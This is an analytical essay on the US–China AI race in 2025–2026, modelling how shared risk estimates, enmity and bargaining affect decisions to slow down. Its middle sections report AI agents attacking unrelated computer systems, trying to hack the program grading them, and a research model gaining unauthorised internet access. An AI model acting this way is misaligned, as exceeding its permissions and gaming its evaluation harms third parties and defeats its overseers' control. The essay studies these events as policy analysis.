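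Still, Britain's position is coherent. A government can agree that nuclear war would be devastating and keep nuclear weapons because it thinks they prevent it. Better famine estimates would change its policy only if they changed its mind about whether deterrence works or how much risk it is worth.

### How much the case can prove

The history of nuclear winter does not clearly show that shared estimates fail. The two sides agreed that an attacker might ruin itself, but they never agreed on a probability, and the best estimates became milder within three years. The research also gave most leaders little new reason to hold fire, because submarines carrying nuclear missiles had already made a successful first strike very unlikely. In November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, a conclusion they could have reached from the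 prospect of retaliation alone.

The case gives even less support to the opposite view, that scientists can stop a race by convincing both sides of the danger. Gorbachev's testimony is the best evidence for that view, but he was a new leader with a failing economy and several other reasons to disarm. The research plausibly strengthened a wish to stop that he already had. It did not produce the same wish in Weinberger, who had read much the same science and asked Congress to support missile defence.

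## Did shared warnings about AI change anyone's course in 2025 and 2026?

The White House had made global dominance in AI its aim in 2025, so warnings about the technology ran against settled policy. But in September 2026 the warnings came from people who were building AI, whereas the scientists who warned about nuclear winter didn't command the missiles. Four of the industry's best-known leaders publicly supported a slower or more careful approach within a single day. The American and Chinese governments were preparing to discuss AI that month.

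### "No day after tomorrow"

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to hold formal talks on governing AI. On 23 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". He ranked this above safety and job losses, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). He thought the Chinese were willing to talk only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead".

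Bessent went further on 8 September, at an event run by the conservative news site Breitbart. If China won the race, he said, "there is no day after tomorrow", and if it pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). He added that even American military spending would no longer be enough to protect the country (CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026)).

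Taken literally, these remarks put Bessent's enmity at 1 or more, but his June ranking requires much less. Suppose he saw a 30 per cent chance of China pulling ahead. China is then the bigger risk whenever the expected harm, 0.3 × *e*, exceeds the chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.07 would be enough if he put that chance at 2 per cent, but it would have to be above 0.83 if he put it at 25 per cent. The June speech is compatible with either estimate. His point about military spending also relies on a factual prediction, that a lead in AI would be decisive.

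He also had practical reasons to make defeat sound final. American states were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, and the week before, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause in AI development. Sina Finance's *美财长急了* (2026) reports the view that Bessent was answering people who opposed new data centres. He also spoke shortly before another meeting between Trump and Xi, when a negotiator might want to sound tough.

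### A resignation and an essay

On the day of the Breitbart event, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large AI model. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives softened their language for the press.

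Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's first post drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

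Both men told the public what people inside the companies believed, but offered no new technical evidence. This is closer to the exchange of opinions in Aumann's theorem than to a scientific discovery. Mok doubts that such an exchange persuades many people. He argues that experts were giving personal, seemingly arbitrary percentages for arbitrary periods, and that these mostly reinforced the opinions of readers who were already worried.

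Four days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

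The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Amodei is the clearest case of a competitor changing his position because of the danger. However, he had worried about AI for years, and he cited events he could observe himself, not other people's estimates. The timing suggests Coxon's resignation might have hurried him, but he doesn't cite it.

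Other leaders responded within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

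They were endorsing a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

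Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without weakening its competitive position much. Amodei thought parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support. He also said that pacing didn't mean halting.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

According to Bauschard's summary of Amodei's essay, democracies can slow down only by as much time as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects could overtake them. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei had suggested a more cautious version, in which a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety.

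The limit this rule sets doesn't depend on the size of the danger. A country with a 12-month lead can slow down by at most 12 months, whether the risk of disaster is 5 per cent or 50. A higher estimate gives the country more reason to use the whole lead, but doesn't raise the limit. Amodei recognises an exception in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

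The rule also makes American safety depend on how far behind China is. The 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's more hopeful 2028 scenario roughly matches the year or two Amodei wants for alignment research. This helps explain why an essay about slowing down also included a call for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

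The first reason is a version of Tan's saviour premium, so it doesn't depend on enmity. So if Amodei believes that Chinese developers are at least as likely to cause a disaster, his rule is very weak evidence of how much he fears Chinese rule.

Amodei's second reason does express enmity, though he doesn't say how much. Bauschard sees a contradiction here, because Amodei warns that AI might escape human control and then assumes that China's systems would stay under the state's control. The criticism isn't quite fair, because Amodei treats loss of control and military domination as alternatives and says that China would be dangerous in either case. His argument still requires both possibilities to be likely enough to matter, and there is little evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control.

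### Trump's reply

Trump responded on 13 September by repeating that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also complained of "negative forces" predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he attacked Amodei and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Breuninger and Haddad, 2026, *Trump says no need for more AI regulation*). He called the campaign against AI a "sick conspiracy" and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*).

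Trump's refusal is poor evidence that a race would continue even if leaders agreed about the danger, because he didn't agree about it. A president who thinks the predicted disasters won't happen can keep racing without much enmity toward a rival. Trump is more like the official who thinks the risk is negligible than the one who would accept a high risk to keep a rival from winning.

He and his allies also distrusted the people giving the warnings and dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. They had reason to be suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in first place might gain from rules that slow its competitors. But that doesn't make the warning false, and Karpf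 agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

The public was more receptive. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. That finding doesn't show what they would accept if a rival stood to gain. Older polls come a little closer to that question. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred fewer rules and the fastest possible development.

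In a 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters could choose safety without feeling that they were helping a rival. Neither poll asked people to assume that China would win if the United States slowed down, and neither included Chinese respondents.

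### How Beijing read the proposal

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proposing an AI slowdown "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The White House rejected the proposal at about the same time. Trump thought a slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media saw it as a plan to contain the country.

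The state-run newspaper *Global Times* asked three Chinese researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while calling for restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

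A state newspaper chose these researchers, so they may not represent Chinese experts in general. Even so, Xiang's objection is accurate. Bessent wanted to speed up and Amodei wanted to slow down, but both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

An unequal offer could still be worth accepting. Suppose a race carries a 40 per cent risk of disaster and China has a 20 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster, while a slowdown on American terms would remove the danger but guarantee an American victory. If China's enmity towards the United States is 0.5, the slowdown is worth 0.5 to China and the race only 0.36. China should refuse only if its enmity is above about 0.77. This depends on China accepting the 40 per cent estimate, and an estimate is harder to accept from a competitor who is also asking for sanctions against you.

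In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Amodei had expressed a similar fear, but his essay probably didn't prompt this warning, since Chinese officials could observe the same incidents and models. The *Qiushi* essay was not a decision to slow down, and it is better evidence that leading figures in both countries recognised the danger than that they agreed on its size.

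### Where the speakers seem to stand

Only Hubinger gave a probability, and none of these speakers gave a figure for enmity. The table is therefore an interpretation of public statements that each speaker made for a particular audience.

| Speaker | Chance of disaster | Enmity | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Less worrying than a Chinese lead | Very high, if he meant his words literally | Whether he was exaggerating |
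| Trump | Low | Unclear, since he wants to win but also negotiates with Xi | Whether he would still race if he believed the warnings |
| Coxon | High | Unstated | Whether he would object to racing if China were certain to go ahead |
| Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade | Unstated | How much risk he thinks others would run |
| Amodei | Serious now, but very small with the right choices | Substantial | Whether his fear is mostly of Chinese rule or of Chinese accidents |
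| China's commerce ministry | Unstated | Opposed to American dominance | Almost everything |

Hubinger's decision to keep working at Anthropic despite his estimate doesn't imply high enmity. He might think that other developers would run a larger risk, or that his own work reduces the danger. Coxon could have left because he thought it wrong to take part, even if he shared all of Hubinger's views about China. Their different choices therefore don't show whether they disagreed about facts or values.

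Amodei and Bessent are a more useful comparison, because Amodei explicitly agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". They disagreed much more about the dangers of the technology and recommended different speeds, but neither was willing to let China take the lead. Their estimates of technical danger seem to have affected how they would use an American lead, and their expectations of China seem to have determined whether they would give it up.

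### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

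The second pause began eight days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, and the public argument may have made it easier for him to stop. But the immediate cause was an incident inside OpenAI, and work resumed after 11 days. The company paused to repair its containment, not to give society or safety research time to catch up.

Anthropic's main change followed more directly from the warnings. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised. Amodei then proposed legislation with audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Concern about rivals therefore still limited how far Anthropic was willing to slow down.

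Trump softened his position on 29 September, 15 days after writing that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. He and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

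The protections against unintended access suggest that the summer's incidents had some influence. Domestic politics probably mattered too. The accord let Trump respond to public anxiety while promising to keep building data centres, and it took away little of the companies' lead. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

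### Talks without a promise to slow down

Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks in May, before the September warnings. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue*, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss pacing in those talks. When Xi visited the White House in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and their governments established a dialogue on superintelligence. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

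In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Bessent sounded friendlier than he had at the Breitbart event, but he may not have changed his mind. An alert channel makes it less likely that one country will mistake an accident for an attack, and it doesn't shorten anyone's lead, so even someone with very high enmity could support it. He had also argued in June that American strength made China willing to talk, so he saw the race and the dialogue as parts of the same policy.

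Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump's statement was a noticeable change from his claim in September that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. Warnings, incidents and the wish for a successful summit could each have contributed, and his public statements don't show which mattered most.

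Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Without a text, the two governments could later disagree about what counts as human involvement, and neither has promised to let the other check its compliance. Even if both keep the agreement, it covers only how militaries use AI, so each country can still build more powerful systems as fast as it can.

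## What could move an actor whom risk estimates do not?

Rivals can want opposite things and still both prefer an agreement to a contest. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that war harms both sides, whoever wins. Two governments that foresee this harm could agree to something close to the war's expected result and avoid fighting.

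In his simplest example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so neither will accept less. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting, even though each wants the whole $100 and cares nothing for the other.

### How a higher risk makes room for a deal

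The risk of disaster in an AI race plays the same role as the losses from fighting in a war. Suppose two evenly matched rivals can either race or safely build superintelligence together and divide control of it. If each has an enmity of 1, a share of control is worth its size, so half is worth 0.5. If both agree that racing has a 10 per cent risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to each. Each will then accept any share above 45 per cent, which leaves a narrow range of possible deals.

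If new research persuades both sides that the risk is 40 per cent, racing is worth 0.3 to each, and each would accept a share as small as 30 per cent. The range of acceptable deals becomes four times as wide, even though the level of enmity is unchanged. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of enmity, assuming that the value of a share rises steadily from the rival's complete victory to one's own.

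| Enmity of both sides | Shares both would accept if a race carries a 10% risk | If it carries a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% to 65% | Any split |
| 1 | 45% to 55% | 30% to 70% |
| 1.5 | 48% to 52% | 43% to 57% |
| 2 | Exactly half | Exactly half |
| 3 | None | None |

Agreement about the danger has less effect as enmity rises, and none when enmity reaches 2. Above 2, each side demands more than an even chance of winning, and demands more as the risk rises, because it would prefer a disaster to an even chance of its rival winning.

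### What stops rivals from agreeing

If deals like these exist, rational rivals need some reason for missing them. Fearon considers three.

Each side has private information about its own strength, and a motive to exaggerate or conceal that strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. AI developers have a similar problem, because proving how good a secret model is may help a rival copy it. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead.

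Suppose both sides in the example have an enmity of 1 and each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. At a 10 per cent risk of disaster, each demands 72 per cent of the control, so no deal is possible. At a 40 per cent risk, each demands 48 per cent, so a deal is just possible. A shared fear of disaster can therefore offset some overconfidence.

The inability to make binding promises is harder to overcome. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim won't be alive to retaliate. In the AI example, suppose secretly breaking an equal split gives the cheater a 90 per cent chance of winning. At an enmity of 1, cheating is the better choice unless the risk of disaster is above 44 per cent. If inspectors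 would catch the project early enough to cut the cheater's chance of winning to 60 per cent, a risk above 17 per cent is enough to deter both sides from cheating.

The third obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that deals both sides prefer to fighting exist even when the prize is indivisible. He thinks the problem is that the sides can't commit to keeping such deals, especially when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. Two equal rivals could hold a lottery for the right to build superintelligence carefully. If their enmity were below 2, both would prefer the lottery to a dangerous race with the same odds, but the loser would still have strong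 reason to start building.

### Making defeat less terrible

The most direct way to move an actor who fears defeat is to lower *e*. Roussel and colleagues find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, states can sustain a mutual pause even if they consider losing control less catastrophic. Benefit sharing works this way, as does its company version, the windfall clause. It suits an actor who fears being poorer or less influential, but a government that expects conquest will care little about promised income it would have no power to collect.

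That government needs a guarantee against domination. Suppose an official thinks domination would be as bad as disaster and 90 per cent likely if the rival won, so her enmity is 0.9. Even if she didn't trust the rival completely, a guarantee could cut that likelihood to 50 per cent. Her enmity would then fall to 0.5 and, with the inputs used earlier, her risk threshold against unilateral restraint would fall from 86 to 44 per cent.

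*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could offer such a guarantee. Patell and Guest mainly want to dissuade other countries from attacking before the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, but they note that the same fear could also push rivals into reckless AI development. They give two reasons to doubt promises made in advance. Once a country has overwhelming power, it may have far more to gain from breaking a promise, and its leaders may have been replaced or changed by that power.

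Many ordinary signals of good faith fail for these reasons. A country that paid a large sum to show its peaceful intentions would prove little, because a would-be conqueror has even more to gain from keeping its victims calm. Public promises are also weak, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest see more hope in escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. But those assets might seem trivial compared with what it could gain by breaking the promise.

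A stronger guarantee would make domination impossible. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to refuse to help subjugate anyone. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who has its parameters can easily undo the training. A rival would also have to believe that there was no second, secret model, and that nobody would turn inventions from a model trained this way into weapons.

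Patell and Guest conclude that a credible guarantee would be very difficult if America were certain to gain such power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. A rival that already doubts the technology would be decisive needs less reassurance, and the guarantee has to last only until that rival catches up. But their proposals would reassure Beijing, not Treasury Secretary Bessent. Lowering his enmity would take a Chinese guarantee, which the same two problems would undermine.

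### Amodei's condition

A verified mutual halt changes the alternative to racing, because an actor that stops no longer leaves its rival free to continue, even if the two remain enemies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote on 6 December 2026 that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. The pause would have to include China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Anthropic had taken much the same position in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

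An actor can consistently refuse to stop alone and still accept a reliable halt by both sides. Suppose it has an enmity of 0.5 and a 60 per cent chance of winning, and its rival would run a 10 per cent risk if left to continue alone. Racing at a 25 per cent risk is then worth 0.6 to the actor, compared with 0.45 for stopping alone and 0.7 for a reliable halt. The order stays the same at any racing risk between 12.5 and 44 per cent, so Amodei's condition is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is. The condition also fits his remark in November that a pause was undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, since a freeze that bound China would meet that objection.

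Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has delayed some work without waiting for anyone else. 杨 reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei therefore seems to object only to a unilateral pause long enough to lose the lead.

International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that Amodei put the chances of a global pause at "very low" but added that "we should try". He also doubted that a halt would last. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he preferred a broader effort to slow development worldwide, including national regulation, controls on chip exports, and limits on training one model on another's outputs. Export controls are hard to include in a bargain because they slow only one side. They might give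 China a reason to negotiate, but they also support its complaint that the slowdown is a plan to contain it.

A more even-handed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on AI risk. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the AI applications they already have, so they would give up less under a halt, which makes it more attractive to someone who values the technology's benefits.

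Checking compliance is the main difficulty. Inspectors would have to examine known projects and rule out hidden ones, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", though nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have called for tools that would make deliberate pacing possible. Beijing dismissed the September appeals as fearmongering, but Singer thinks its position could change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

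Even a well-designed halt won't appeal to actors who are certain of winning, who are dying and want a cure soon, or who expect the other side to cheat successfully.

### Making the rival's system safer

Sharing safety techniques lowers the chance that the rival causes a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* lists joint work on such techniques as one way rivals can cooperate, along with preventing misuse and helping society adapt. This joint work could move an actor who races mainly because it thinks the rival is careless, a motive Tan calls the saviour premium.

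Suppose such an actor has an enmity of 0.2 and a 60 per cent chance of winning a race. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent if it races and 40 per cent if the rival works alone. Racing is worth 0.64 and restraint 0.48, so it races. Shared techniques then cut the risk to 10 per cent if the rival works alone, but only to 25 per cent in a race, because racing developers have less time to use them. Restraint is now worth 0.72 and racing 0.69, so the actor holds back. At an enmity of 0.9, the same techniques raise the value of restraint only from 0.06 to 0.09, while racing is worth 0.48, so the actor still races.

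A technique that keeps an AI system under its owner's control also poses a problem for someone who fears domination, because a tyrant could use it too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may make catastrophic misuse by its owners more likely. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a partial improvement in safety can also lead cautious rivals to deploy sooner.

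### Deterring a breakaway

Deterrence lowers the chance that racing will succeed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a system modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to build superintelligence, others would disable its project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Each country would hold back because it would know that others would respond this way.

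Suppose a halt is worth 0.7 to a government with an enmity of 1. If breaking away would give it a 90 per cent chance of winning, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, then breaking away is worth 0.72 and the government should do it. But if the rival has an even chance of wrecking the project and leaving both sides in a tenser standoff worth 0.6, the value of breaking away falls to 0.66, and the government should keep to the halt.

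*Against racing to AGI* raises several objections:

- Cyberattacks and sabotage may stop working as projects improve their security, perhaps using AI to fix their own weaknesses. Only missiles would then be left.
- Better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, so the threat can delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it.
- A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there.
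- Countries would have reason to train AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

Deterrence also works only on leaders who already expect their rivals to attack, and they are likely to expect an attack only if they think those rivals regard superintelligence as extremely dangerous or decisive. Deterrence is therefore a poor substitute for shared beliefs, though it can work between governments that share those beliefs even if they share nothing else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think it deserves study, because a race could lead to nuclear war too, and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

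### When defeat is worse than disaster

An actor with an enmity of 1.5 might have a 60 per cent chance of winning and face a 40 per cent risk of disaster if it races. If it stopped alone, its rival would still run a 10 per cent risk. Racing is worth 0.24 to the actor, and stopping alone is worth −0.45. Even a race certain to end in disaster would be worth 0, which is better than −0.45, so no risk estimate can make the actor stop alone. At a 40 per cent risk, it would stop alone only if guarantees reduced its enmity to about 0.45.

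Sharing safety techniques with the rival makes things worse from this actor's point of view. If the rival's risk when working alone falls from 10 per cent to zero, the value of restraint to the actor falls from −0.45 to −0.5, because the outcome it dreads most, a rival victory without catastrophe, becomes more likely. The actor wants its own project to be safe and its rival's to fail, so it would see an offer to share safety research with that rival as helping the enemy.

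A mutual halt can still move this actor, since it prevents the rival's victory. The actor should accept any reliable halt that it values above 0.24. If it values the halt at 0.7, it should accept even if the rival has up to a 40 per cent chance of cheating successfully. An actor with an enmity of 0.5 could tolerate a chance of up to 88 per cent, so the more hostile government will insist on stricter inspections. That government is also the most likely to refuse inspectors access to its laboratories, which may be the biggest practical obstacle to such a halt.

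A threat deters such an actor if it can actually stop the actor's project, but may not if it only makes the project more likely to end in disaster. The same actor is also alarming as an enforcer. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is secretly about to win. An attack would certainly prevent this but might start a catastrophic nuclear war. If a halt is worth 0.7 and nuclear war counts as disaster, the actor should, by its own values, attack at any risk of war below 17 per cent. An actor with an enmity of 0.5 should attack only if the risk is below about 3 per cent. High enmity therefore makes an actor's threats more believable, but it also makes false alarms much more dangerous.

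### Changing who decides

Persuading this actor to hold back unilaterally would mean reducing its enmity by more than two-thirds, but a country's policy can change without anyone changing their mind. If most of its voters have an enmity of 0.4, they should already prefer restraint at a 40 per cent risk. An election, a legislature or a party revolt would then only have to give them more influence. Nuclear winter research may be a precedent, since Gromyko and Gorbachev had access to much the same science, but it was Gorbachev, the new leader, who responded to it.

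Fearon deliberately set aside wars that leaders choose because other people suffer the harm, but he thought them very important in practice. He also suspected that when the issue in dispute seems impossible to divide, the cause is usually domestic politics. The rulers of 17th-century Europe traded territory more easily than their successors could, partly because nationalism later made such bargains politically damaging at home.

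The American public seems open to a mutual halt. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That doesn't show that they would accept a Chinese victory, but a mutual halt wouldn't require them to. Political leaders are a greater obstacle than the public. Leicht wrote in September that Trump wasn't interested in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. He added that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating a slowdown themselves.

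Domestic politics can also prevent a bargain. Even if a change of government brings in a more flexible leader, a later government can abandon the agreement, so a rival will want terms that don't depend on who is in office. Leaders also help shape the public opinion that constrains them. An administration that has told voters there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins will find it harder to persuade them to accept an agreement that leaves China undefeated.
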